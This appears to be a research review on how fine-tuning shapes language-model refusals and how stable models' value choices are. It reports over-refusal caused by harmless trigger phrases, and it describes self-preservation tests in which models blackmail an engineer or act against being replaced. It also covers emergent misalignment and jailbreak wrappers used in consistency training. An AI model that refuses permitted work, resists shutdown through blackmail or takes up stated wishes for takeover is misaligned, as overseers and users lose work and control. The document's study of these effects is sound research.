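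The test concerns a user's values, not the model's own. A model could misjudge what a user cares about and still refuse harmful requests because they are harmful. The result matters for safety training only if the same bias appears when examples change the model's weights, a question Ashkinaze and colleagues leave to future work.

### Harmless phrases that become triggers

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* tests this kind of learning directly on refusals. The researchers removed the harm from training requests, so that one about a theft from a filing cabinet became one about legally retrieving documents from it. They call what remains a refusal trigger, and they had GPT-4o rewrite each trigger at three levels. Level 1 changed the wording but kept every object and action, Level 2 could drop one object or action, and Level 3 could drop several. A Level 3 rewrite might be a question about safely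 obtaining documents from an office.

They fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 with most of its refusals removed, using harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary instructions paired with answers. The training minimized

L = α × (loss on refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on answers).

The table shows the percentage of harmless requests that the model refused.

| Harmless request | Before training | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
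|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3.6 | 71.4 | 100.0 |
| Level 1 | 3.2 | 70.6 | 100.0 |
| Level 2 | 3.2 | 64.3 | 99.6 |
| Level 3 | 2.0 | 45.4 | 96.4 |

With α = 1, only the refusals count, so a model that refuses everything fits the data perfectly, and the last column is weak evidence about triggers. In the more informative α = 0.2 column, refusals became less common as requests moved away from the training examples, which suggests that the model had learned to treat the examples' harmless content as a reason to refuse. But replacing the wording at Level 1 barely changed the refusal rate, so the learned cue was broader than a list of words, though it still had nothing to do with harm.

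The researchers' remedy is to add the triggers to the training data with helpful answers. With 248 such examples, the model refused 21% of a set of ordinary user requests, compared with 57% when the answered examples were about 22,000 general instructions. When they used Level 2 or Level 3 rewritings instead of the triggers, refusals rose to 55% and 60%, respectively. The surface-heuristic account predicts this result, since the counterexamples mainly corrected the cues they covered. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* reports more harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench with the triggers (8.0%) than with the general instructions (1.4%). The comparison also makes the remedy look better than it is, because the model trained with general instructions refused 96% of school mathematics problems and had evidently come close to refusing everything.

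To create their counterexamples, Liu and colleagues mask one token of a harmful request at a time and record how much the log-probability of the refusal changes. Another model then writes harmless requests containing the most influential words. These requests add cases where C and S differ to the training data.

### The apology and the reason

The reply can also encourage a shortcut. Kim and Kim split a typical refusal into a stock apology, which they call the statement, and the reason that follows it. They trained base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 refusals, and varied only the form of the refusals. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with two test sets in each column.

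| Form of the refusals in training | Harmful requests answered (%) | Harmless but alarming requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Statement and reason | 2 and 2 | 39 and 41 |
| Statement alone | 3 and 2 | 48 and 44 |
| "Thank you for asking!" and reason | 2 and 4 | 44 and 46 |
| Statement in 15 varied styles, and reason | 2 and 2 | 55 and 55 |
| Reason alone | 2 and 6 | 71 and 60 |
| Reason that names the requested act | 4 and 5 | 80 and 72 |

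Models trained without the statement refused far fewer harmless requests than models trained with it, but answered a few more harmful ones. On four sets of disguised harmful requests, the two were about equally safe.

In the third row, thanking the user did nearly as much damage as apologizing, which suggests that the damage comes largely from having a fixed opening. This is probably because a fixed opening puts the decision in one early token, which a model can predict from a few alarming words, whereas it has to use more of the request to write a reason that names the act.

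In another experiment, Kim and Kim added the statement only to refusals of requests containing one chosen word, about 51 of the 256. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless requests containing it, down from 88%. For "kill", the share fell from 82% to 76%, a difference of only three requests out of 50. For "money", it fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when the statement was attached to any of the other words. So a stock phrase can make a model refuse more requests containing a particular word, but the size of the effect varies by word, and some of it doesn't depend on which word was chosen.

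### Imitation, reasons and preferences

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three ways of training base models to refuse. Plain fine-tuning imitates good replies. Training with reasons does the same, but each safety example includes a chain of reasoning before the decision. The third method, odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), uses a good reply y⁺ and a bad reply y⁻ to each request and minimizes

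L = L_imitation − λ log σ(log [odds(y⁺) / odds(y⁻)]), where odds(y) = p(y) / (1 − p(y)).

The added term rewards the model for making the good reply more likely relative to the bad one, so the model learns which replies to avoid as well as which to imitate. The table gives percentages. WildJailbreak consists of disguised harmful requests, and StrongREJECT mixes direct requests with several known disguises.

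| Model and training | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 |
| plain | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| with reasons | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 59.1 | 72.1 | 0.4 |
| plain | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| with reasons | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
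| Qwen3 8B, base | 51.2 | 33.3 | 17.2 |
| plain | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| with reasons | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

Plain fine-tuning did worst overall. It modestly improved resistance to the disguised prompts in WildJailbreak but greatly increased over-refusal. Adding reasons reduced over-refusal in all three models but hardly helped on WildJailbreak, where ORPO was far ahead.

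Some of ORPO's advantage may come from its data, because it needs pairs of replies and so had a different training set, with 11,179 prompts instead of 20,000. The researchers counted over-refusals with a phrase search, which could miss a refusal phrased as an argument. Gemma also did worse on a set of knowledge questions after training with reasons (40% to 44% correct) than after plain training (53% to 55%). Small differences mean little, because 18 of 256 harmless prompts flipped from refusal to compliance when the researchers ran the same Gemma model twice with greedy decoding.

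The models also represented refusal differently depending on the training method. In all three models, the refusal directions from plain training and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from training with reasons. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal signal peaked in the middle layers after plain training and ORPO but rose gradually through the network after training with reasons. Models trained to refuse much the same requests can therefore compute the refusal differently. Nguyen and colleagues found no method that spread refusal widely through the network, preserved general ability and still let small edits correct mistakes.

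The training method also affects how well refusals survive later fine-tuning on harmless material. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six methods and found that, with up to 50,000 tokens of training, they differed little in resistance to attacks. With more data, plain fine-tuning weakened resistance the most and ORPO the least. The ORPO pairs included unsafe replies as the ones to avoid, which gave it safety information that plain fine-tuning lacked. This extra information can't fully explain the result, because another preference method was trained on the same kind of pairs and did nearly as badly as plain fine-tuning.

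### Training for the same answer

If irrelevant features of a request change a model's reply, developers can train the model to ignore them. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, had a model answer a plain request, then trained it to give the same reply when irrelevant text surrounded the request. Like retraining on past-tense requests or training a model to recover from a bad start, this adds cases that the original examples left out. Developers don't have to write new replies, because the model generates them.

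For harmful requests, the researchers kept only the 830 to 1,330 examples where the model refused the plain version but answered the wrapped one. After training, the success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash in the ClearHarm test set fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. Some of the test's wrappers had also appeared in training, so this figure only partly measures how the model handles new ones. The model also refused more harmless requests that looked harmful. Some extra caution was unsurprising because every example in this training was a refusal, and Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples would reduce it.

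They also tried matching the model's activations instead of its replies, by minimizing the average over layers l and token positions t of

‖h(wrapped) − h₀(plain)‖²,

where h₀ is the activation before training. Averaged over two test sets, this left 38.1% of attacks successful, against 5.7% for matching replies, but the model still answered 88.3% of the harmless requests, against 75.5%.

Training a smaller model to resist users' mistaken opinions by matching its replies to the two versions of a request pushed its activations for the two versions further apart. A model can evidently learn to reply consistently without representing the two versions as the same request. It may process the wrapper as a special case and compute the same answer differently.

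Consistency training addresses only the first half of the two-sided test, and only for the changes of form that people choose to include. It also treats the reply to the plain request as correct, so it could have made the model consistently unsafe if the researchers had not filtered out unsafe replies.

### Teaching the reasons behind the rules

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to make good conduct generalize. The tests put a model in charge of a task and give it a chance to reach its goal by wrongdoing, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 took such chances 22% of the time. The researchers trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then generated a second set of examples using extra instructions that encouraged the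 assistant to discuss its values, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets, but training on the second reduced the rate to about 3%.

A smaller set that looked much less like the test worked as well. In these conversations, a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice, so the assistant itself is never tempted. The resulting model also behaved better in a broad automated assessment than models trained on near-copies of the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also trained on near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

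The role of reasons is less certain than the title suggests. The most important step in producing the advice conversations was having Claude rewrite each reply to fit its constitution. Leaving out that step raised the rate of wrongdoing to 19%, but the rewriting could have improved the advice as well as the reasons for it. Better examples of any kind might have had a similar effect.

In the same report, Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often in a test scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude, which fits the persona account. The name affects which character the model is playing but has no bearing on whether sabotage is acceptable. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that when the model detaches from the Claude character, it falls back on what pretraining taught it about AIs in stories.

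Li and colleagues' cheese experiment used documents to supply reasons in a more controlled way. In a more realistic version, the documents explained a set of principles about self-preservation, and the later training used only simple conversations. The researchers then tested the models as email agents that discover they may be replaced. The rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training on conversations with written reasoning but without the documents lowered the rate only to 48% and 14%, though with much more data it did as well in Qwen3-32B.

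Li and colleagues also compared a bare list of five rules with two longer versions, one that explained the values behind each rule and one that broke the rules into many subrules. Both longer versions improved conduct. Qwen2.5-32B twisted its own safety policies to justify harm in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with subrules, and 2% with explanations. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* gives an example in which a model treats its own deletion as the kind of irreversible action that a rule is meant to prevent. According to the article, nobody has tested the method against stronger training pressure such as reinforcement learning.

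These laboratory studies measure how models respond to temptation in long tasks, not whether rewording a request changes a refusal, so they are only indirect evidence about fragile refusals. They do show that examples of the same good behavior can generalize very differently, depending on what else the model has learned about why the behavior is good.

### Narrow training with broad effects

A model can also learn something much broader than its developers intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming answers that contained security flaws. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) recount in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the model then expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world when asked questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Training on secure code didn't produce it, and according to *Re-Emergent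 Misalignment* (2025), neither did training on insecure code presented as educational.

In the educational version, an important control, the code was still insecure, but writing it no longer exposed an unsuspecting user to risk. If the model had learned only features of the code, this framing should have had little effect. The model apparently generalized from what the act meant, which is the kind of morally relevant difference the second half of the two-sided test is meant to detect.

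The spread to other topics also needs an explanation, because a rule about writing flawed code would have fitted the examples, which never mentioned violence or power. For training on flawed code to affect answers on those topics, the model must already connect them internally. The simplest proposal is that it has a general representation of good and bad conduct, which the training changed. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found some support for this. Narrow training shifted the activations for the training prompts and for unrelated test questions in partly overlapping ways. The model's activations before that training also helped predict which questions it would later answer badly.

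Good conduct can also spread beyond what a model was trained on, but unwanted behavior can spread with it. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained models separately on each of 15 values. Training on one value brought out related values and sometimes contrasting ones. Positive values made the models safer, but every value also made them more flattering.

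If there is such a representation, a model's position on it is easy to change. Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on 5,400 coding examples in a single pass, then asked them to complete sentences, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship when trained on secure code, but about confronting the person with a gun when trained on insecure code. Models that were better aligned at the start lost more alignment, although the researchers allow that this may only reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

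Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it with both random seeds, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. In the affected runs, the models' other behavior deteriorated late in training, after they had acquired an average of 93% of the coding skill, so learning the narrow task didn't require the broad change. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, tried different learning schedules and found no strong case of a model that fitted the narrow data equally well and behaved better elsewhere. These results could both hold if the broad change happens while the model is learning the last part of the narrow task.

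The measurements are also disputed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the measured rate for the same replies changes substantially with the judge or threshold used, and that a single rate can mix up misalignment with a general loss of ability. The cause of the misalignment is also unsettled, because researchers have tested the competing theories on different models and data.

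*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the phenomenon more brittle than earlier work implied. At first, a few good examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately. After the researchers adjusted for a surface property of the data while preserving its meaning, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The researchers found no stable internal change that consistently predicted when misalignment began, and they suggest that some of the reported misalignment reflects surface properties of the training data. If so, even the best evidence for a general representation of conduct is partly subject to the ambiguity it seemed to avoid, since the bad examples may also have taught the models something about form.

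## Value choices that survive rewording

A refusal test measures both what a model favors and whether it is willing to answer. Researchers can largely separate the two by asking a model to choose between two acceptable options and then rewording the question. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) tested a range of models on about 8,000 questions covering more than 300 topics. Large models answered paraphrases of the same question about as consistently as human participants did, or more so. They were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. Moore and colleagues regard this kind of consistency as necessary for having a value, but add that the values a model holds consistently must also be the right ones.

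### Fifty clinical dilemmas

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces VALUEPRISM, a test made up of 50 medical cases, each with a patient's story and two incompatible recommendations. In one case, a very premature baby has severe bleeding in the brain. Her parents want all life-sustaining treatment to continue, while several clinicians worry that it has become disproportionate. The choice is between continuing intensive care and switching to comfort care. A language model drafted the cases, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 they reviewed, often because medical evidence rather than values settled the question.

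The cases involve four principles of medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding foreseeable harm) and justice (balancing individual and public goods fairly). Each recommendation is scored +1 on a principle if it promotes it, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it is neutral. Neither recommendation in a case is better on every principle, so choosing either one involves a trade-off.

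The researchers gave every case to 12 models ten times each at temperature 1, telling them to answer as an experienced physician and recommend one of the two options. Twenty-five US physicians answered each case once. Neither the models nor the physicians saw the tags.

In a typical model, at least nine of the ten replies agreed in 82% of the cases. The physicians were much more divided. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of them chose the same option. The models were about as consistent on the cases that divided the physicians as on the others, with an average correlation of almost exactly zero between model consistency and physician agreement. But asking one model ten times is more like asking one physician ten times than like polling 25 physicians. No physician answered the same case twice, so the experiment can't show whether a model is more consistent than an individual physician.

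To infer priorities from the choices, Chandak and colleagues subtract the second option's tag from the first option's for each value v in each case i. The difference, Δᵢᵥ, runs from −2 to 2. If pᵢ is the share of replies that choose the first option, they fit

log [pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)] = Σᵥ wᵥ Δᵢᵥ.

The weight wᵥ is large if the model tends to choose whichever option does better on value v. A second formula turns the four weights into shares that add up to 1:

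πᵥ = exp(wᵥ / T\*) / Σᵤ exp(wᵤ / T\*).

T\* is 0.262, the setting that best recovered the known priorities of 500 simulated decision-makers. The table shows the percentage shares for the physicians as a group and for four of the models.

| Decision-maker | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 physicians, pooled | 43.7 | 28.6 | 14.8 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2 | 35.5 | 22.2 | 11.1 |
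| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5 | 21.8 | 52.6 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6 | 15.8 | 11.1 | 44.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1 | 67.6 | 12.1 | 14.2 |

Individual physicians also varied widely. Eight of the 12 models were closer to the pooled profile than the most distant 5% of physicians were. Some of the eight, such as Claude Opus 4.5, were still further from it than a typical physician was.

The shares make the priorities look stronger than they are. Converting GPT-5.2's shares back to weights gives a gap between beneficence and autonomy of 0.262 × ln(67.6 / 6.1) ≈ 0.63. If one option is a point better on beneficence and a point worse on autonomy, the first formula predicts that GPT-5.2 will choose it only about 65% of the time. Yet in 80% of the cases, the model gave nearly the same answer every time. The four weights describe a general leaning, and much of this consistency must come from case details that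 the tags leave out.

When physicians retagged the cases without seeing the original tags, the top value changed for six of the 12 models, even though the models' decisions were the same. So VALUEPRISM gives good evidence that the models choose consistently, but weaker evidence about which values their choices express.

### Rewording the facts and reversing them

A consistent choice could still depend on the exact wording of the case. To check this, Chandak and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on reworded versions of all 50 cases. They separated each case into neutral background and phrases that carried a value, such as a statement of what the patient wants. They then paraphrased one of these phrases at a time, at five strengths, from changing about 20% of its words to changing all of them. As a control, they reversed what a phrase said, so that, for example,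 a patient who preferred treatment A now preferred treatment B. They also reran the original cases to measure how much the models' choices varied when the wording stayed the same.

A flip is a reply that differs from the model's majority choice on the original case. In the unchanged cases, 3% of replies were flips. In the paraphrased cases, the average flip rate stayed below 9% at every paraphrase strength and did not differ significantly from the rate in the unchanged cases (p = 0.58). Stronger paraphrases produced slightly more flips, but paraphrase strength explained less than 0.3% of the variation. Reversing a phrase raised the flip rate to 23%.

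The reversals are the second half of the two-sided test. They make a morally relevant change to the case and keep the rest the same. Without them, a model that always recommended the more cautious treatment would pass the test.

Some of the gap between the average near 9% and the 3% noise floor probably comes from how the researchers calculated the floor. They used the same reruns to define the majority decision and to measure departures from it, so the majority fits those reruns as well as possible and the floor is too low for close cases. The statistical test also compares ranks rather than averages, so if most cases never flip under either condition, it can easily miss a few that flip often. The safest reading is that paraphrasing left most decisions unchanged and may have changed some close ones.

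The 23% is harder to judge, because nobody knows what the right figure would be. Suppose a model recommends treatment A although the patient prefers B. If the phrase is reversed so that the patient prefers A, the model has even more reason to recommend A and shouldn't change its recommendation. A reversed phrase may also concern only one of several values in conflict. A sharper test would check whether each reversal moved the choice toward the option the new facts favor, instead of counting all changes together.

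Models' judgments of everyday disputes show a similar pattern. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Surface edits flipped 7.5% of the models' verdicts, which is largely within the 4% to 13% that changed without any edit. Changing the point of view flipped 24.3%. Flips were most common in morally ambiguous cases, and a model's inconsistency without edits predicted how often edits would flip its verdict. As with refusals, near-ties between verdicts seem to contribute to the flips.

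Some of these flips may be reasonable responses to who is telling the story. The researchers describe the change in point of view as preserving the content, and the events do stay the same. But a first-person account of a quarrel comes from one of the people involved, and a careful reader allows for that, whereas a neutral third-person account gives the reader no reason to do so.

### The same choice inside a different task

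In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the model's task, which paraphrasing the facts of a case leaves unchanged. They asked models to choose between two options either with no setting or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, made more than 1.2 million choices across these five contexts.

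In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes", and two, democracy and life expectancy, were factual. For each trait and model, the researchers compared the choices made in every pair of contexts, and these differed significantly in 37% of the 300 comparisons. The share was 40% for matters of taste and 31% for the factual traits. Llama 3.1 8B was the least sensitive to context and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the most.

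In tests on Llama 3.3 70B, context made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%). Smaller changes did so less often, with paraphrasing at 3 of 30 (10%) and temperature at 8 of 150 (5%). At the usual threshold, about 5% of comparisons would be significant by chance alone. Temperature therefore had no detectable effect, and the three significant results for paraphrasing are very weak evidence of an effect, since one or two would be expected by chance. These figures show how often a difference was detectable, not how large it was, and the paraphrase control covers only one model.

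The second experiment tested a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that models have coherent utilities, meaning numbers that represent how much they value each outcome. The models chose between pairs drawn from 50 outcomes, such as preventing a death in a particular region, receiving money, or stopping an AI's shutdown. The researchers fitted a Thurstone model, which in its standard form says that

P(A over B) = Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)].

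Here μ is an outcome's utility, σ is the noise in judging it, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If the utilities are equal, the model chooses A half the time. If A's utility is higher by the combined noise, it chooses A 84% of the time.

The overall order of the outcomes hardly depended on context. The average rank correlation between contexts was 0.96, partly because some comparisons are easy, such as saving a life versus going into debt. Closer comparisons were less stable, and 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. When the task was a school essay, preventing changes to an AI's own values or design ranked higher in Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices than preventing one death in a given world region, for six of the seven regions. The same was true for two regions when the task was a video script and for none in the other three contexts.

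Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates by dividing one outcome's utility by another's. For the median pair, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. This measure exaggerates the instability somewhat, because it uses only the two most extreme of five estimates and because a ratio can change enormously when the utility in the denominator is close to zero. The paraphrase control comes from the country questions, so it doesn't show how much ordinary rewording would change the exchange rates.

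A change of context isn't clearly a trivial perturbation. The country that best suits a video script and its audience could differ from the one that best suits a news article. The model may be predicting what such a text would contain rather than expressing its own preference, and Trhlik and colleagues did not try to distinguish the two. This explanation is weak for the factual traits, because life expectancy is the same in a Reddit post as in an essay. It also seems weak for the value of a human life, though people do write about that differently in different settings.

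The persona account can explain these results fairly easily, since a video script is written for the user to speak and a Reddit post suggests a certain kind of author. All five models moved toward favoring the Global South in the video script and toward the Global North when the question came with no setting. But the bare question also produced its own style of reasoning, formal and heavily hedged, so the answers to it don't show the models' preferences free of context.

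### Political statements in three languages

Translation changes a statement's words but is meant to preserve its meaning. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis. They ran the questionnaire four times in each of English, Spanish and French. To separate the effects of language and wording, they also paraphrased the statements within each language by machine-translating them into German and back.

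The models gave similar answers to the original and paraphrased statements. The correlation across statements ranged from 0.79 to 0.97, depending on the model and language. With all models pooled, it was 0.920 in English, 0.927 in Spanish and 0.944 in French. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, had the lowest correlations in all three languages.

Even so, the English paraphrases moved four of the five models to the right on the economic axis, by 0.9 to 2.5 points on a scale from −10 to 10. Correlation measures whether the answers rise and fall together, so it would stay high if a model became slightly more favorable to every pro-market statement, even though the small changes would add up in the total. The researchers collected the two sets of answers in separate sessions, so the shift may not come from wording alone.

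The models' broad political positions mostly stayed the same when the language changed. All five models stayed on the economic left in all three languages, and 14 of the 15 placements were on the libertarian side of the social axis. The exception was GPT-3.5 in French, which moved from −5.7 to −0.9 on the economic axis and just crossed the middle of the social one. But comparisons between models were unreliable, because four or five of the ten pairs changed order when the language changed from English to Spanish or French. Some of those pairs were nearly tied in English.

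Mistranslation could explain the shifts. Levy Yeyati and colleagues checked the official Spanish version and found ten statements whose meaning had changed, but leaving them out did not reverse any of the robust shifts between Spanish and English. Independent machine translations into Spanish and French also reproduced most of the differences. Results on a second political questionnaire also varied by language, but not in the same ways. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also discuss a 2026 study by Weeber and colleagues, which found very few differences across five European languages using statements from voting-advice tools.

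These results suggest that a model that leans left in one wording or language usually leans left in another, but that its exact position depends on the questionnaire. Even an accurate translation may change the question slightly, because terms like "the state" or "the free market" carry different associations in French and English politics.

### "Should I" and "Is it permissible"

The clearest apparent failure of moral stability comes from the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. In the related footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push someone into its path. Pfeffer and colleagues had concluded that OpenAI's reasoning models give more utilitarian answers, meaning they more often accept one death to prevent several. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated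 their study with other versions of the question. The table shows how many times out of 100 each of four models answered "Yes" to each version.

| Dilemma and model | Names the dilemma, "Should I …?" | Describes the dilemma, "Should I …?" | Names the dilemma, "Is it morally permissible …?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever: GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| Lever: GPT-4o mini | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Lever: o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 |
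| Lever: o3 | 86 | 94 | 97 |
| Footbridge: GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Footbridge: GPT-4o mini | 7 | 0 | 92 |
| Footbridge: o3-mini | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| Footbridge: o3 | 5 | 43 | 9 |

GPT-4o's "Yes" answers to the lever question rose from 14% to 99% after rewording, mostly because it started giving clear answers. In the original version, it refused or gave no clear answer 69% of the time and said "No" only 17% of the time. Himmelreich concludes that safety refusals had hidden a utilitarian default, and attributes the refusals to the advisory question "Should I …?".

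That explanation is incomplete, because the version that described the dilemma kept "Should I" and got "Yes" every time. Perhaps the model hesitated only when the question both asked for advice and gave no details. The clear answers in the original version were also almost evenly split, which would be surprising if the model firmly favored "Yes" but hesitated to say so.

The two questions also differ in meaning. An act can be permissible without being what one should do, so someone could consistently answer "Yes" to one and "No" to the other. GPT-4o mini's answers about the footbridge fit this pattern, with 92% "Yes" for permissible and at most 7% for "Should I". But the model probably wasn't making that distinction. On the lever, it said "Yes" even when the prompt reversed the meanings of "Yes" and "No", which suggests a habit of agreeing.

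The reasoning models' answers about the footbridge are better evidence of instability. Describing the dilemma instead of naming it raised o3-mini's "Yes" rate from 2% to 71%, although the description adds no information for a model that already knows the dilemma. Here too, refusals account for much of the change, since o3-mini declined to answer 86% of the time when the dilemma was only named, but never when it was described.

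Himmelreich also found that GPT-4o's answers changed without any rewording. It answered "Yes" to the original lever question 30% of the time on March 5 and 14% on March 14, with the same model version and settings. Answers were stable within each session, so a noise floor measured in a single afternoon would not have included this shift. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or servers, which would mean that part of the apparent moral judgment did not come from the model.

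### Personality scores and value ladders

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. Using a framework called PERSIST, they had open models fill out personality questionnaires by rating statements about themselves from 1 to 5. They collected more than 2 million responses, using 250 question orders and 100 paraphrases of each question. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, the ratings of a single question had a standard deviation above 0.3.

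If a model answers 4 nine times out of ten and 3 the other time, its answers have a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. That much variation matters for some purposes, but it is compatible with a fairly steady self-description, especially on a scale where the line between "agree" and "strongly agree" is vague.

Reordering the questions, a seemingly trivial change, caused most of the variation. It had an effect only when the earlier questions and the model's answers were in its context. Reordering therefore changed the conversation before each question but not the question itself, much as an earlier turn did in Jordan's tests of opinion questions. Paraphrasing added significantly to the variation only in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters. Tosato and colleagues used a model to write the paraphrases, and two of the researchers checked them, so most of the paraphrases probably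 kept the original meaning. The questionnaires are a weaker guide to values, because rating one's own agreeableness isn't a choice with anything at stake, and they haven't been formally validated for language models.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, change the content on purpose. They wrote 100 "value ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome that become steadily more desirable. A ladder might run from a village getting clean water one day a week to getting it every day. They compared every rung with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. If a model prefers clean water twice a week to some other outcome, it should also prefer clean water every day to that outcome. Its win rates should therefore never fall from one rung to the next:

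p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇.

Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5% of the sequences met this condition, with a range of 10.1% to 80.1%. When the models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time, but they did not always follow the same order when comparing those rungs with something else.

This test measures responsiveness, so its failures don't show that paraphrasing changes a model's values. It is also very strict. If each of the six steps in a sequence had an independent 92% chance of going the right way, about 60% of sequences would pass. With 20 trials per comparison, one changed reply moves a win rate by five percentage points, enough to make a sequence fail. Ajayi and colleagues argue that noise would affect all topics equally, but failures were most common for personal freedom and religion. However, noise has more effect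 on close choices, and some topics may contain more of them.

The condition can also be too lenient, because a flat sequence passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, but its win rates were notably flat, and a separate test found a significant trend in only 58% of its sequences, the lowest share of any configuration. A flat sequence is reasonable when the other outcome is far better or far worse than every rung, but a model that ignored the rungs would also produce one, so the score can't distinguish a firm preference from insensitivity to the rungs.

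The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. Reasoning raised the share of orderly sequences in all three sizes of GPT-5.4, from 25.3% to 58.2% in the smallest, and Himmelreich's reasoning models answered more consistently about the lever. In PERSIST, however, reasoning made the ratings more variable. Tosato and colleagues ran that comparison at temperature 0.6, so the model could reason differently on each attempt and reach a different rating. Reasoning may make a model's choices more consistent with one another but also make each answer more subject to chance.

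### What a stable choice leaves open

Most of the stability in VALUEPRISM comes from decisions that are unlike refusals. Both recommendations in a case are medically reasonable, so the model can follow the instruction to choose without doing anything its safety training discourages. Only 9 of the 6,000 replies were refusals. When Chandak and colleagues removed the instruction, about 99% of replies still recommended an option, so the instruction was not what made the models decisive. But a harmful request creates a conflict between the model's training to be helpful and its training to be safe, and a model that weighs two treatments consistently could still be inconsistent in resolving that conflict.

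The rewordings also differ, because Chandak and colleagues' paraphrases weren't meant to change the answer, whereas many tests of refusals use wordings chosen because they get models to comply. A fairer comparison is with ordinary rewordings of harmful requests, such as Zhou and colleagues' translations and paraphrases, which turned a safe reply unsafe at least once in four attempts for 5% to 13% of requests. VALUEPRISM's rates count single replies, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable, but they give little reason to think that value choices are stable while refusals are fragile. Researchers could settle this by applying the same paraphrases and reversals to harmful requests and clinical cases, in the same models, and counting flips in the same way.

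No one has shown that the clinical choices would also hold up under pressure from a patient who argues with the recommendation, claims to be a doctor, or keeps asking. VALUEPRISM has a single turn and nobody who wants a particular answer. The rewording test also made models reply in a fixed format that allowed only the two choices. The main experiment let them write freely because Chandak and colleagues thought a fixed format might alter the decision.

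A stable choice may still reflect a bias. GPT-5.2's low weight on autonomy would affect every patient who asked it for advice, and asking again would usually produce the same recommendation. Patients can get a second opinion from a doctor with different priorities, but many patients may rely on the same model. Chandak and colleagues call this risk a "deployment monoculture". The 12 models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did, but the risk remains because a patient normally consults only one model.

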